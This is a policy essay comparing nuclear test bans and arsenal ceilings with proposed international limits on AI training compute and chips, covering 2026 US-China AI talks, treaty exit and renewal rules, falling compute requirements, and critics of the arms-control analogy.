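The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed on the term. Xinhua calls it the AI Dialogue in its list. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

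The incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban. A closer model is their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which required immediate notice of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The AI channel has no public definition of a reportable incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

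US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he hoped to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping humans in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could give each side some idea of how the other measures dangerous abilities, which would help prepare for an exemption or a cap, but they commit neither side to withholding a model.

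Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that both favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for joint work on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. The two countries had already made a narrower commitment in 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans should control decisions to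 use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the November session of the dialogue. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still gave November as the date of the next session. Abiri suggests that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

None of these agreements limits compute. They don't cap training runs or chips, and they don't require either country to declare what it has. The existing limits on China's access to chips come from American export controls, which the US government tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own, and that China was probably many years behind.

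An agreed limit looks unlikely soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that could hold AI back. That would seem to exclude an open treaty like the CTBT, though perhaps not a narrow deal with China. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Companies face the same pressure. When Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have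 to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

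## How long test bans and arsenal ceilings have lasted

Trump's November 2026 visit to Shenzhen also included a three-way meeting with Xi and President Putin of Russia, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. New START had expired in February, so no treaty limited the size of any of their arsenals. But none of the three countries had openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996.

### How the ceilings ended

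| Ceiling | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Its five-year term ran out in October 1977 | Both sides kept to the limits while they negotiated SALT II |
| SALT II | Neither side ratified it, and the United States deliberately exceeded it in November 1986 | The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being |
| START I | Its 15-year term ran out in December 2009 | New START took effect 14 months later |
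| INF Treaty | The United States withdrew in August 2019 | Both countries went back to developing missiles of the banned ranges |
| New START | It expired in February 2026, after a ten-year term and a five-year extension | No successor |

The United States breached SALT II publicly. President Reagan had promised not to undercut the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union also observed it. He dropped this promise in 1986, citing Soviet violations that included the SS-25 missile. The United States considered the SS-25 a second new type of land-based missile, when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviet Union called it an update of an old type. On November 28, the US Air Force fitted cruise missiles to one more B-52, which exceeded the treaty's combined limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired eleven months earlier even if it had been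 ratified.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over one missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even at banned ranges. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal, but together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

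Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometers, and in January 2019 it put the launcher and the missile's container on display. American officials stayed away because no one can judge a missile's range from its container. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned. The American charge was probably right, and NATO's members endorsed it. Russia also complained that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. That complaint had some basis, because sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

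### After New START

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but said in January, "If it expires, it expires" (The Moscow Times, 2026). He never formally replied to the offer.

On the day the treaty ended, Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated", according to TWZ (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several, according to RFE/RL.

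In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Liang (2026) recounts that American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but the White House press secretary knew of no agreement. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) point out that such a promise keeps the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or verification. Each side could decide for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon.

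Both countries could expand quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads the United States could add to its existing forces:

| Force | Warheads it could add | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for weapons already stored at the bases |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | Many months, as each submarine returns to port |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Longer, with 50 empty silos alone taking several years to refill |

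Filling every submarine missile would add more warheads but leave commanders fewer options for small strikes. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, between 200 and 300 to its submarines, and hundreds to its bombers.

The Shenzhen meeting did little to prevent this. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that a formal nuclear dialogue among the three countries, Britain and France has produced no tangible results since it began in 2010. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate.

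### The record of the test bans

The Partial Test Ban has been in force for 63 years, and no party has openly broken it. The Threshold Test Ban has a five-year term, as SALT I did, but it renews automatically unless one side gives notice. It has renewed seven times since 1990.

States have long observed the CTBT, although it has never taken effect. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and only North Korea is known to have tested any since, most recently in September 2017. The nine years after that test are the longest period without a known nuclear explosion since 1945.

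Earlier voluntary halts ended in renewed testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. France stopped in 1992, then carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996 before it signed the CTBT. A voluntary halt can therefore last for years and still end as soon as a government wants to test again.

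Russia weakened the current norm against nuclear testing in 2023 by withdrawing its ratification of the CTBT. It remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did.

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant exploding warheads or testing delivery systems such as missiles. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear test explosions, while the military already tests missiles regularly. Russia had also just tested two delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, without exploding a warhead. Vice President Vance said the arsenal sometimes needed testing to make sure it worked,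 which could have meant either. The energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Even so, Putin asked his officials that November for proposals on preparing a Russian test. The United States has not announced a nuclear explosion since the order, and the blast NNSA set off in Nevada in September 2026 was chemical.

At the CTBT's thirtieth anniversary in autumn 2026, the Arms Control Association said the moratorium faced unprecedented challenges. Its director, Daryl Kimball, urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show that they are not conducting very small explosions. Advocates had proposed this in 2005, but some governments called it premature. Such measures are more urgent now because, after the American accusation against China, "an equal basis" could mean small American explosions to match the alleged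 Chinese ones.

### Why the test bans have lasted longer

SALT I, START I and New START had expiry dates. Keeping one of these ceilings eventually required negotiating a new one, so a government that wanted to be rid of it only had to wait. Two treaties without an expiry date, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty, lasted 30 and 31 years, about twice as long as START I or New START. That is a tiny sample, and both treaties still ended, so the lack of an expiry date does not protect a limit from a government determined to leave.

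A ban on all tests also sets a clear limit of zero, which governments don't have to renegotiate when their forces change. Kimball notes that the five main nuclear powers agree that the ban prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. But a limit of zero doesn't by itself explain much about why some agreements last. The INF Treaty had a ceiling of zero and collapsed, while the Threshold Test Ban allows explosions of up to 150 kilotons and survived. Very low-yield tests are also hard to detect, even though a total ban clearly prohibits them.

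Breaches of a test ban are usually detectable above a yield of a few hundred tons, so a government would find it difficult to test secretly and still benefit from the ban. Detection matters less if a government is willing to leave openly, as the United States did with SALT II. Of the five ceilings, only the INF Treaty ended over a hidden violation.

The best explanation for why test bans have outlasted arsenal ceilings is that the established nuclear powers had little military need to keep testing. The United States can maintain its warheads without nuclear explosions, and the other established powers also had working designs when they stopped testing. Governments that badly wanted more test data, such as the Soviet Union in 1961 and France in 1995, ended their moratoriums. Ceilings, by contrast, limited weapons that military planners still wanted to build or keep ready. As China's arsenal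 grew, many American officials came to see the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads as too low, but they had little new reason to test.

The American lead in test experience probably helps too, because it gives the United States a reason not to resume testing. It can't explain why China has held back, since China might learn more from new tests than the United States would. China may expect that testing first would harm it diplomatically and free the United States to test as well. The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 despite the argument that a ban would preserve the American lead.

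### The case for the ceilings

A limit can last because it requires little change from the countries that accept it. The Partial Test Ban is the clearest example, because it allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted about two thirds of all its tests underground after the ban. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, concludes that the ban did little to slow the growth of arsenals.

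Arsenal ceilings coincided with a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Test bans removed no warheads, so if the aim is to reduce the damage a nuclear war could do, New START may have done more in 15 years than the Partial Test Ban has in 60.

The ceilings only partly explain why arsenals shrank. Woolf argues that Washington and Moscow decided they needed fewer weapons as their relations improved, then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. They also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 and 1992 through parallel announcements rather than a treaty. Neither START I nor New START required anyone to dismantle warheads. But a government is more likely to carry out cuts if it can check that its rival is cutting too, and START I allowed such checks.

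The ceilings also look more durable as a series than individually. SALT II's limits influenced both arsenals from 1979 to 1986, and START I or New START was in force for all but 14 months between December 1994 and February 2026. The series ended when the two governments failed to agree on another treaty. A replacement may be hard to get. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements and found 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

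### Finke's exit conditions for an AI agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) asks when countries should loosen a limit on AI training. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a training cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose. A relaxation condition is a test that must be met before the cap rises, and a termination condition ends the agreement.

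Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with criteria for judging when its purpose had been achieved and the parties could end it. Most of their exit rules cover a country that wants to leave early. START I, for example, allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered a party's supreme interests. New START shortened the notice to three months.

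Finke grades possible conditions on four qualities. Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen.

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
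| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favors the last condition. But researchers do not agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke considers a panel of experts, a list of problems to solve, and trials in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, but does not recommend a specific standard. The incident record is a poor substitute because it covers only the models the cap allows, so it is little help in judging more powerful ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

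Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties failed to agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and led to binding limits two years later. Finke would put the limit first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

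This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it has the same weakness as New START, because the agreement ends unless the parties act to extend it. As Finke acknowledges, developers who expected it to end could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. Automatic renewal, as in the Threshold Test Ban, would be safer. Either country could still leave at the end of a term, but it would have to announce its decision. Some governments might refuse to sign an agreement that renews automatically, in which case Finke's version might be the only one available.

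Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice, mainly in case an outsider began to catch up. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

A four-month notice period may protect the country that leaves an AI agreement more than the countries that stay, because the departing country could prepare its code, data and chips during those months and then complete a frontier run in 15 days. Notice may also give little protection if a country can stop complying as soon as it gives notice. The United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty but suspended its obligations at the same time, which allowed it to test a new missile soon after it left. An AI agreement should require inspections to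 continue throughout the notice period and treat any party that suspends them as in violation.

### Keeping a training cap up to date

A training cap has a clear line, but the line can't be zero unless countries want to stop training altogether. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

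after five years to hold ability at the same level. A run of that size would cost about $3,000 on rented chips. Finke's relaxation conditions would move the cap in the other direction. The parties might therefore have to lower it for several years because of better methods, then raise it once they considered AI safer. They could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, but nobody can forecast the progress of methods five years ahead.

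The temptation to break the cap would also grow. After five years of progress at the same rate, an illegal training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would produce a model that takes about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. Nuclear test bans have faced less of this pressure because established powers learned to manage without test explosions. If MIRI's restrictions on research worked, they would reduce both the need to lower the cap and the reward for breaking it.

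### Renewing a hardware cap

A hardware cap would need regular renegotiation as chips, efficiency and the demand for ordinary AI services changed. Each renegotiation is a chance to fail. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success, a ceiling with five-year terms would need five renewals to last 30 years, and its chance of getting there would be

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

An agreement with 15-year terms would need only one renewal and have an 80% chance of lasting, but its numerical limits could be badly out of date by the time it came up for renewal.

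Governments can avoid this trade-off with a treaty that stays in force while its numerical limits change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already controls, without ratifying a new treaty. The United States and China would probably insist that both approve any change to a chip ceiling. If they failed to agree, the old ceiling and chip ratings could stay in force. This automatic renewal would give them more time to negotiate but would not guarantee a result, because pressure to leave would still build if one country badly wanted more chips.

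If a training cap lapsed, a country with enough chips could start a frontier run the same day. Expanding capacity after a hardware cap lapsed would take at least several months, because the country would have to obtain chips and build data centers, and this work could be visible from outside. If an agreement includes both caps, the hardware cap should therefore expire later.

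## Where AI training and chips differ from nuclear weapons

Even a compute limit with good renewal rules would lack some of the conditions that made nuclear limits workable. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see one fortunate similarity, which is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs (fissile material for bombs and advanced chips for AI). But they think the differences matter more. Some mainly weaken training caps, while others mainly weaken hardware caps.

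### Copying the weights

A test ban can tolerate late detection, because a state still needs years to turn what it learned into weapons. An illegal training run ends with a working model, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send a trillion-weight model, about a terabyte, abroad in

(8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10¹⁰ bits a second) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

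Nuclear designs can spread too. Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network sold Libya drawings of a warhead, but Libya did not have the fissile material to build it. Someone who receives a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a terabyte of weights. MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

Under the arsenal treaties, Russia could also confirm that a silo was gone after the United States blew it up, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that nobody knows how to prove that an AI model has been deleted. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way. Staff may have taken a copy before inspectors arrived, and a developer that wanted to keep its model could extract it from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could.

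Copying a model weakens a hardware cap much less, because the chips needed to run the copies can't be copied. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s could run at most about 100 copies of a trillion-weight model, compared with ten million on Colossus 2. A hardware cap would still stop a violator from running millions of copies, but it would protect little against harm that one copy could do, such as helping someone design a biological weapon.

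The best answer is to detect a training run before it ends. Daley wants data centers to prove what their chips are doing throughout training, which could work for a run that lasts weeks at a known site. Barnett, who works at MIRI, goes further, arguing that preventing a dangerous model from being trained would be far easier than containing it, because once it exists, governments would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it.

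### The falling compute needed for a given ability

A treaty can set a yield threshold without revising it later, because a 150-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1974. More accurate missiles made smaller warheads more useful, but that took decades. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls much faster.

How much faster is unclear. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite comes from data that end in 2023 and mostly leave out post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei guessed around fourfold in 2025, and a study of open models that year found about threefold.

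Two other estimates are much higher. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It finds a yearly fall of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

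The intervals are wide because the evidence is poor. A common method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through those few points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce an estimated improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 240 million times. Developers also rarely publish their training compute, and some train models to do well on the tests.

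The choice of estimate makes a large difference to a fixed cap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a run at MIRI's cap is worth

10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

of today's training after t years.

| Yearly factor g | Worth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years | Time until it matches a current frontier run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.5 years |
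| 10 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.4 years |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 years |

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, a developer could legally match today's frontier after about three years. A training run started then on 16 H100s outside any monitored site would take about two and a half years to do the same. A run started a year later would take about three months.

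But a cap would probably slow this progress. The high estimates measure how little compute developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached. They are weaker evidence of how fast anyone could pass today's frontier without large training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who could not increase the size of their runs would miss these extra gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*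 calculates that with runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of every eight. At that rate, a factor of 1.9 a year, it would take about 11 years before a model like today's best could be trained under MIRI's cap.

That result is encouraging for a cap, but the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. More recent figures show no sign of a slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Larger training runs may explain some of the change, so these figures can't be converted directly into a yearly factor.

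Falling compute requirements weaken a hardware cap as well, since the same chips can train better models every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if requirements fall threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. But a hardware cap also limits the experiments researchers use to find better methods, so it would probably remain effective longer than a training cap.

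One reply is to restrict the research itself, as MIRI proposes. Barnett thinks this is feasible while only a few people can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing. The restriction would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research. Daley instead defends training compute as a temporary warning sign, because a large training run is a visible industrial event, and expects that verifiers will have to monitor something else later.

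### Ability gained without a large run

A nuclear device's yield is fixed once it explodes, and a designer can't learn from ten small explosions what one large explosion would show. AI developers, by contrast, can improve a model after its main training run, or get much of the benefit of a large run from smaller ones.

The most familiar way to improve a model after pretraining is reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits it with much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o. A training cap can cover reinforcement learning if it counts post-training compute, including the compute used to generate text during that training.

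A training cap does not cover extra computing when people use the model. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. With 50 attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This helps only if someone can recognize the correct answer, as with a computer program or a proof that software can check. It also takes 50 times as much computing, so a hardware cap would limit it. Barnett similarly argues that if a model needs a great deal of computing to reach dangerous abilities, only large clusters can provide it, and a treaty would already have inspectors there.

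Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which they call distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, BERT, and needed only 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a run at MIRI's cap could reproduce most of the ability of a model trained with

10²⁴ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

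BERT was tiny by current standards, so the saving for a modern model could be quite different. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from. If everyone observed a cap, distillation would mostly spread the abilities of existing models, a much smaller threat than a new frontier model. But MIRI's draft leaves those existing models in use, including many that anyone can download.

A group could also train one model on many small clusters connected over the internet. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s could pass MIRI's cap in about 15 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. Under MIRI's draft, they would count as a single cluster, but inspectors would have trouble finding them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though he accepts that a competent group might avoid detection.

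All four methods undermine training caps more than hardware caps, because they avoid the large training run but still need chips. The best response is therefore to combine a training cap with hardware controls, though this works less well against distillation, which can be done with few chips.

### Commercial chips in private hands

The governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the missiles and had no civilian use for them. In AI, companies own most of the chips and build most of the models. Companies built 51 notable models from 2023 and governments built two, according to a count that Klyman and Piliero cite.

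This is a bigger problem for a hardware cap than for a training cap. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour used earlier, a busy H100 earns

2.50 × 24 × 365 ≈ $22,000 a year,

so scrapping a million of them would give up about $22 billion a year in rent. An empty silo costs its owner no income. A training cap on its own would still impose large costs, but companies could keep using their chips to run existing models.

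Private ownership also changes the politics. Missile makers had an interest in larger arsenals, but their main customer was the government that signed the treaty. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against limits and the public to become more dependent on their products. He therefore wants any agreement to let people keep using existing models.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel and agree not to enrich uranium itself. AI has no such line, because a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast a little, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, which is why Iran's program caused so much dispute. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium,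 but they have no comparable test for a chip.

Existing treaties show that governments can accept responsibility for private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, and under the Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero suggest as a model, states are responsible for what their companies do in space. It also helps that chip sales leave invoices and customs records, few factories make advanced chips, and a small number of large data centers hold most of the computing power. Barnett would keep computing power concentrated by having small customers rent it over the internet instead of buying chips, but he warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

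### Parity and the value of a lead

The American and Soviet governments accepted ceilings partly because each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. A few hundred extra warheads would not have changed that. One difference Klyman and Piliero list is that the advantages of AI do not plateau in this way. If a lead in AI could grow into a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have much less reason to accept a limit.

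A simple calculation shows how this affects verification. Let V be the value of successful cheating, P the penalty for getting caught and q the chance of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

q > V ÷ (V + P).

If a few hidden warheads are worth a tenth of the penalty, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a state from hiding them. If a decisive lead in AI is worth 20 times the penalty, the chance of detection must exceed 95%. A verification system that was good enough for New START could therefore be inadequate for AI, even if it detected violations equally well.

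Parity seems to have mattered more for nuclear ceilings than for test bans. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed on their first ceilings in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles. But they had signed the Partial Test Ban in 1963, when the American arsenal was several times larger than the Soviet one. The CTBT's signatories also ranged from the United States, which had conducted more than 1,000 tests, to countries that had conducted none.

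The lack of parity between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle to a hardware cap than to a training cap, because American companies own most of the world's chips. Equal hardware ceilings would require the United States to give up far more than China, while a fixed ratio would make China's disadvantage permanent. A training cap can set the same limit for both countries. However, the possibility of a decisive lead is a serious problem for both kinds of cap, particularly for a training cap if one secret run could produce that lead.

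Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Leads have been short so far, and Scher and colleagues put the American one at about six months, but automated AI research could lengthen it. They argue that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so the country that built it first would be in as much danger as its rivals. That would make the countries mutually vulnerable, but it would support a treaty only if both governments believed it.

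McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests graduated reciprocation as a way to start without parity. In this Cold War idea, one power takes a small voluntary step to reduce risk and keeps urging its rivals to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to try this with AI, since it trails the leaders and cares less about military advantage. For the same reasons, a European step would probably have little influence on Washington or Beijing.

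### The critics of the analogy

The harshest criticism comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. They call it "a category error" to apply the count-and-cap logic of arms control to AI. In their view, AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons, and states compete over the computing power, factories, energy and skilled people behind it. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in any inventory. (According to a footnote, Claude largely wrote this section of the paper, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it.)

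Their political argument is that China would sign a treaty and then cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies comply. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They add that a side that obeys a limit learns less about the restricted technology than a side that cheats. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access. They think the Western advantage in these inputs could last up to ten years with good enforcement.

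Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot count a model's capabilities or uses. That is a good objection to a treaty on AI weapons or uses, but compute limits apply to inputs. They treat GPU-hours, the time that AI chips spend computing, as impossible to inspect or cap, yet the export controls they recommend depend on rating chips and knowing where they are. They also describe serious gaps in those controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. These gaps would weaken export controls as well as a treaty.

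The advantage of denying chips to China is that it does not require China's consent, and if it fails, the United States has not slowed its own developers. But this is an advantage only if the main danger is China getting ahead. If the danger is that any developer could lose control of its AI, denial leaves the leading American companies free to create that danger.

Their view of the nuclear record is also too bleak. Russia probably did break the INF Treaty, but American accusations that the Soviet Union had violated the Threshold Test Ban rested largely on a measurement error.

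Klyman and Piliero are less hostile to agreements. They accept that governments can limit who gets enough compute to build advanced models, but think it will be nearly impossible to stop misuse or copying afterward, so they would focus mostly on rules of behavior. They cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers rather than the ships themselves and so did not become outdated as navies changed. They suggest a similar agreement could require notice of large training runs.

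McNamara also finds the analogy useful within limits. AI is easier to replicate than a nuclear weapon, private companies play a much larger part in its safety, and it has uses throughout society, which makes it hard to agree on which dangers to ban. But governments could track chips as they track uranium, and a treaty could attach a stigma to dangerous AI practices, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did to new nuclear arsenals. That stigma took time to build, since states needed about 25 years to negotiate the treaty and bring it into force.

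### Borrowing methods rather than strategy

Daley accepts much of this criticism. He writes that the analogy "is methodological, not strategic." Nuclear arms control offers ways to work out what inspectors must observe, who has to reveal it, which secrets that exposes, and whether a warning would come in time. It cannot show that the United States and China have a common interest in restraint, and Daley says verification cannot create one.

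Baker argues that with the right preparation, the secrecy, cost and legal authority problems of inspecting AI training on thousands of specialized chips could be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and a limited inspection system that governments could expand later. He assumes that developers can't avoid the rules by using ordinary commercial chips.

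This defense works well against the complaint about parity, because an inspection method can be sound whether or not the two sides are equal. It also helps with private ownership, since inspectors already visit civilian nuclear plants. It is much weaker against copying and falling compute requirements, which undermine the methods themselves. A training cap that adopted the test bans' fixed threshold and tolerance of late detection would fail even if both governments wanted it to work.

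The table shows how far each difference undermines the two analogies, between training caps and test bans and between hardware caps and arsenal ceilings.

| Feature of AI | Training cap compared with a test ban | Hardware cap compared with an arsenal ceiling | Which analogy it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has the weights can copy them | Detection after the run comes too late | Chips still limit how many copies can run | Event |
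| The compute needed for a given ability falls | A fixed cap allows better models every year | The same chips train better models, but the cap also limits research | Both, the event analogy sooner |
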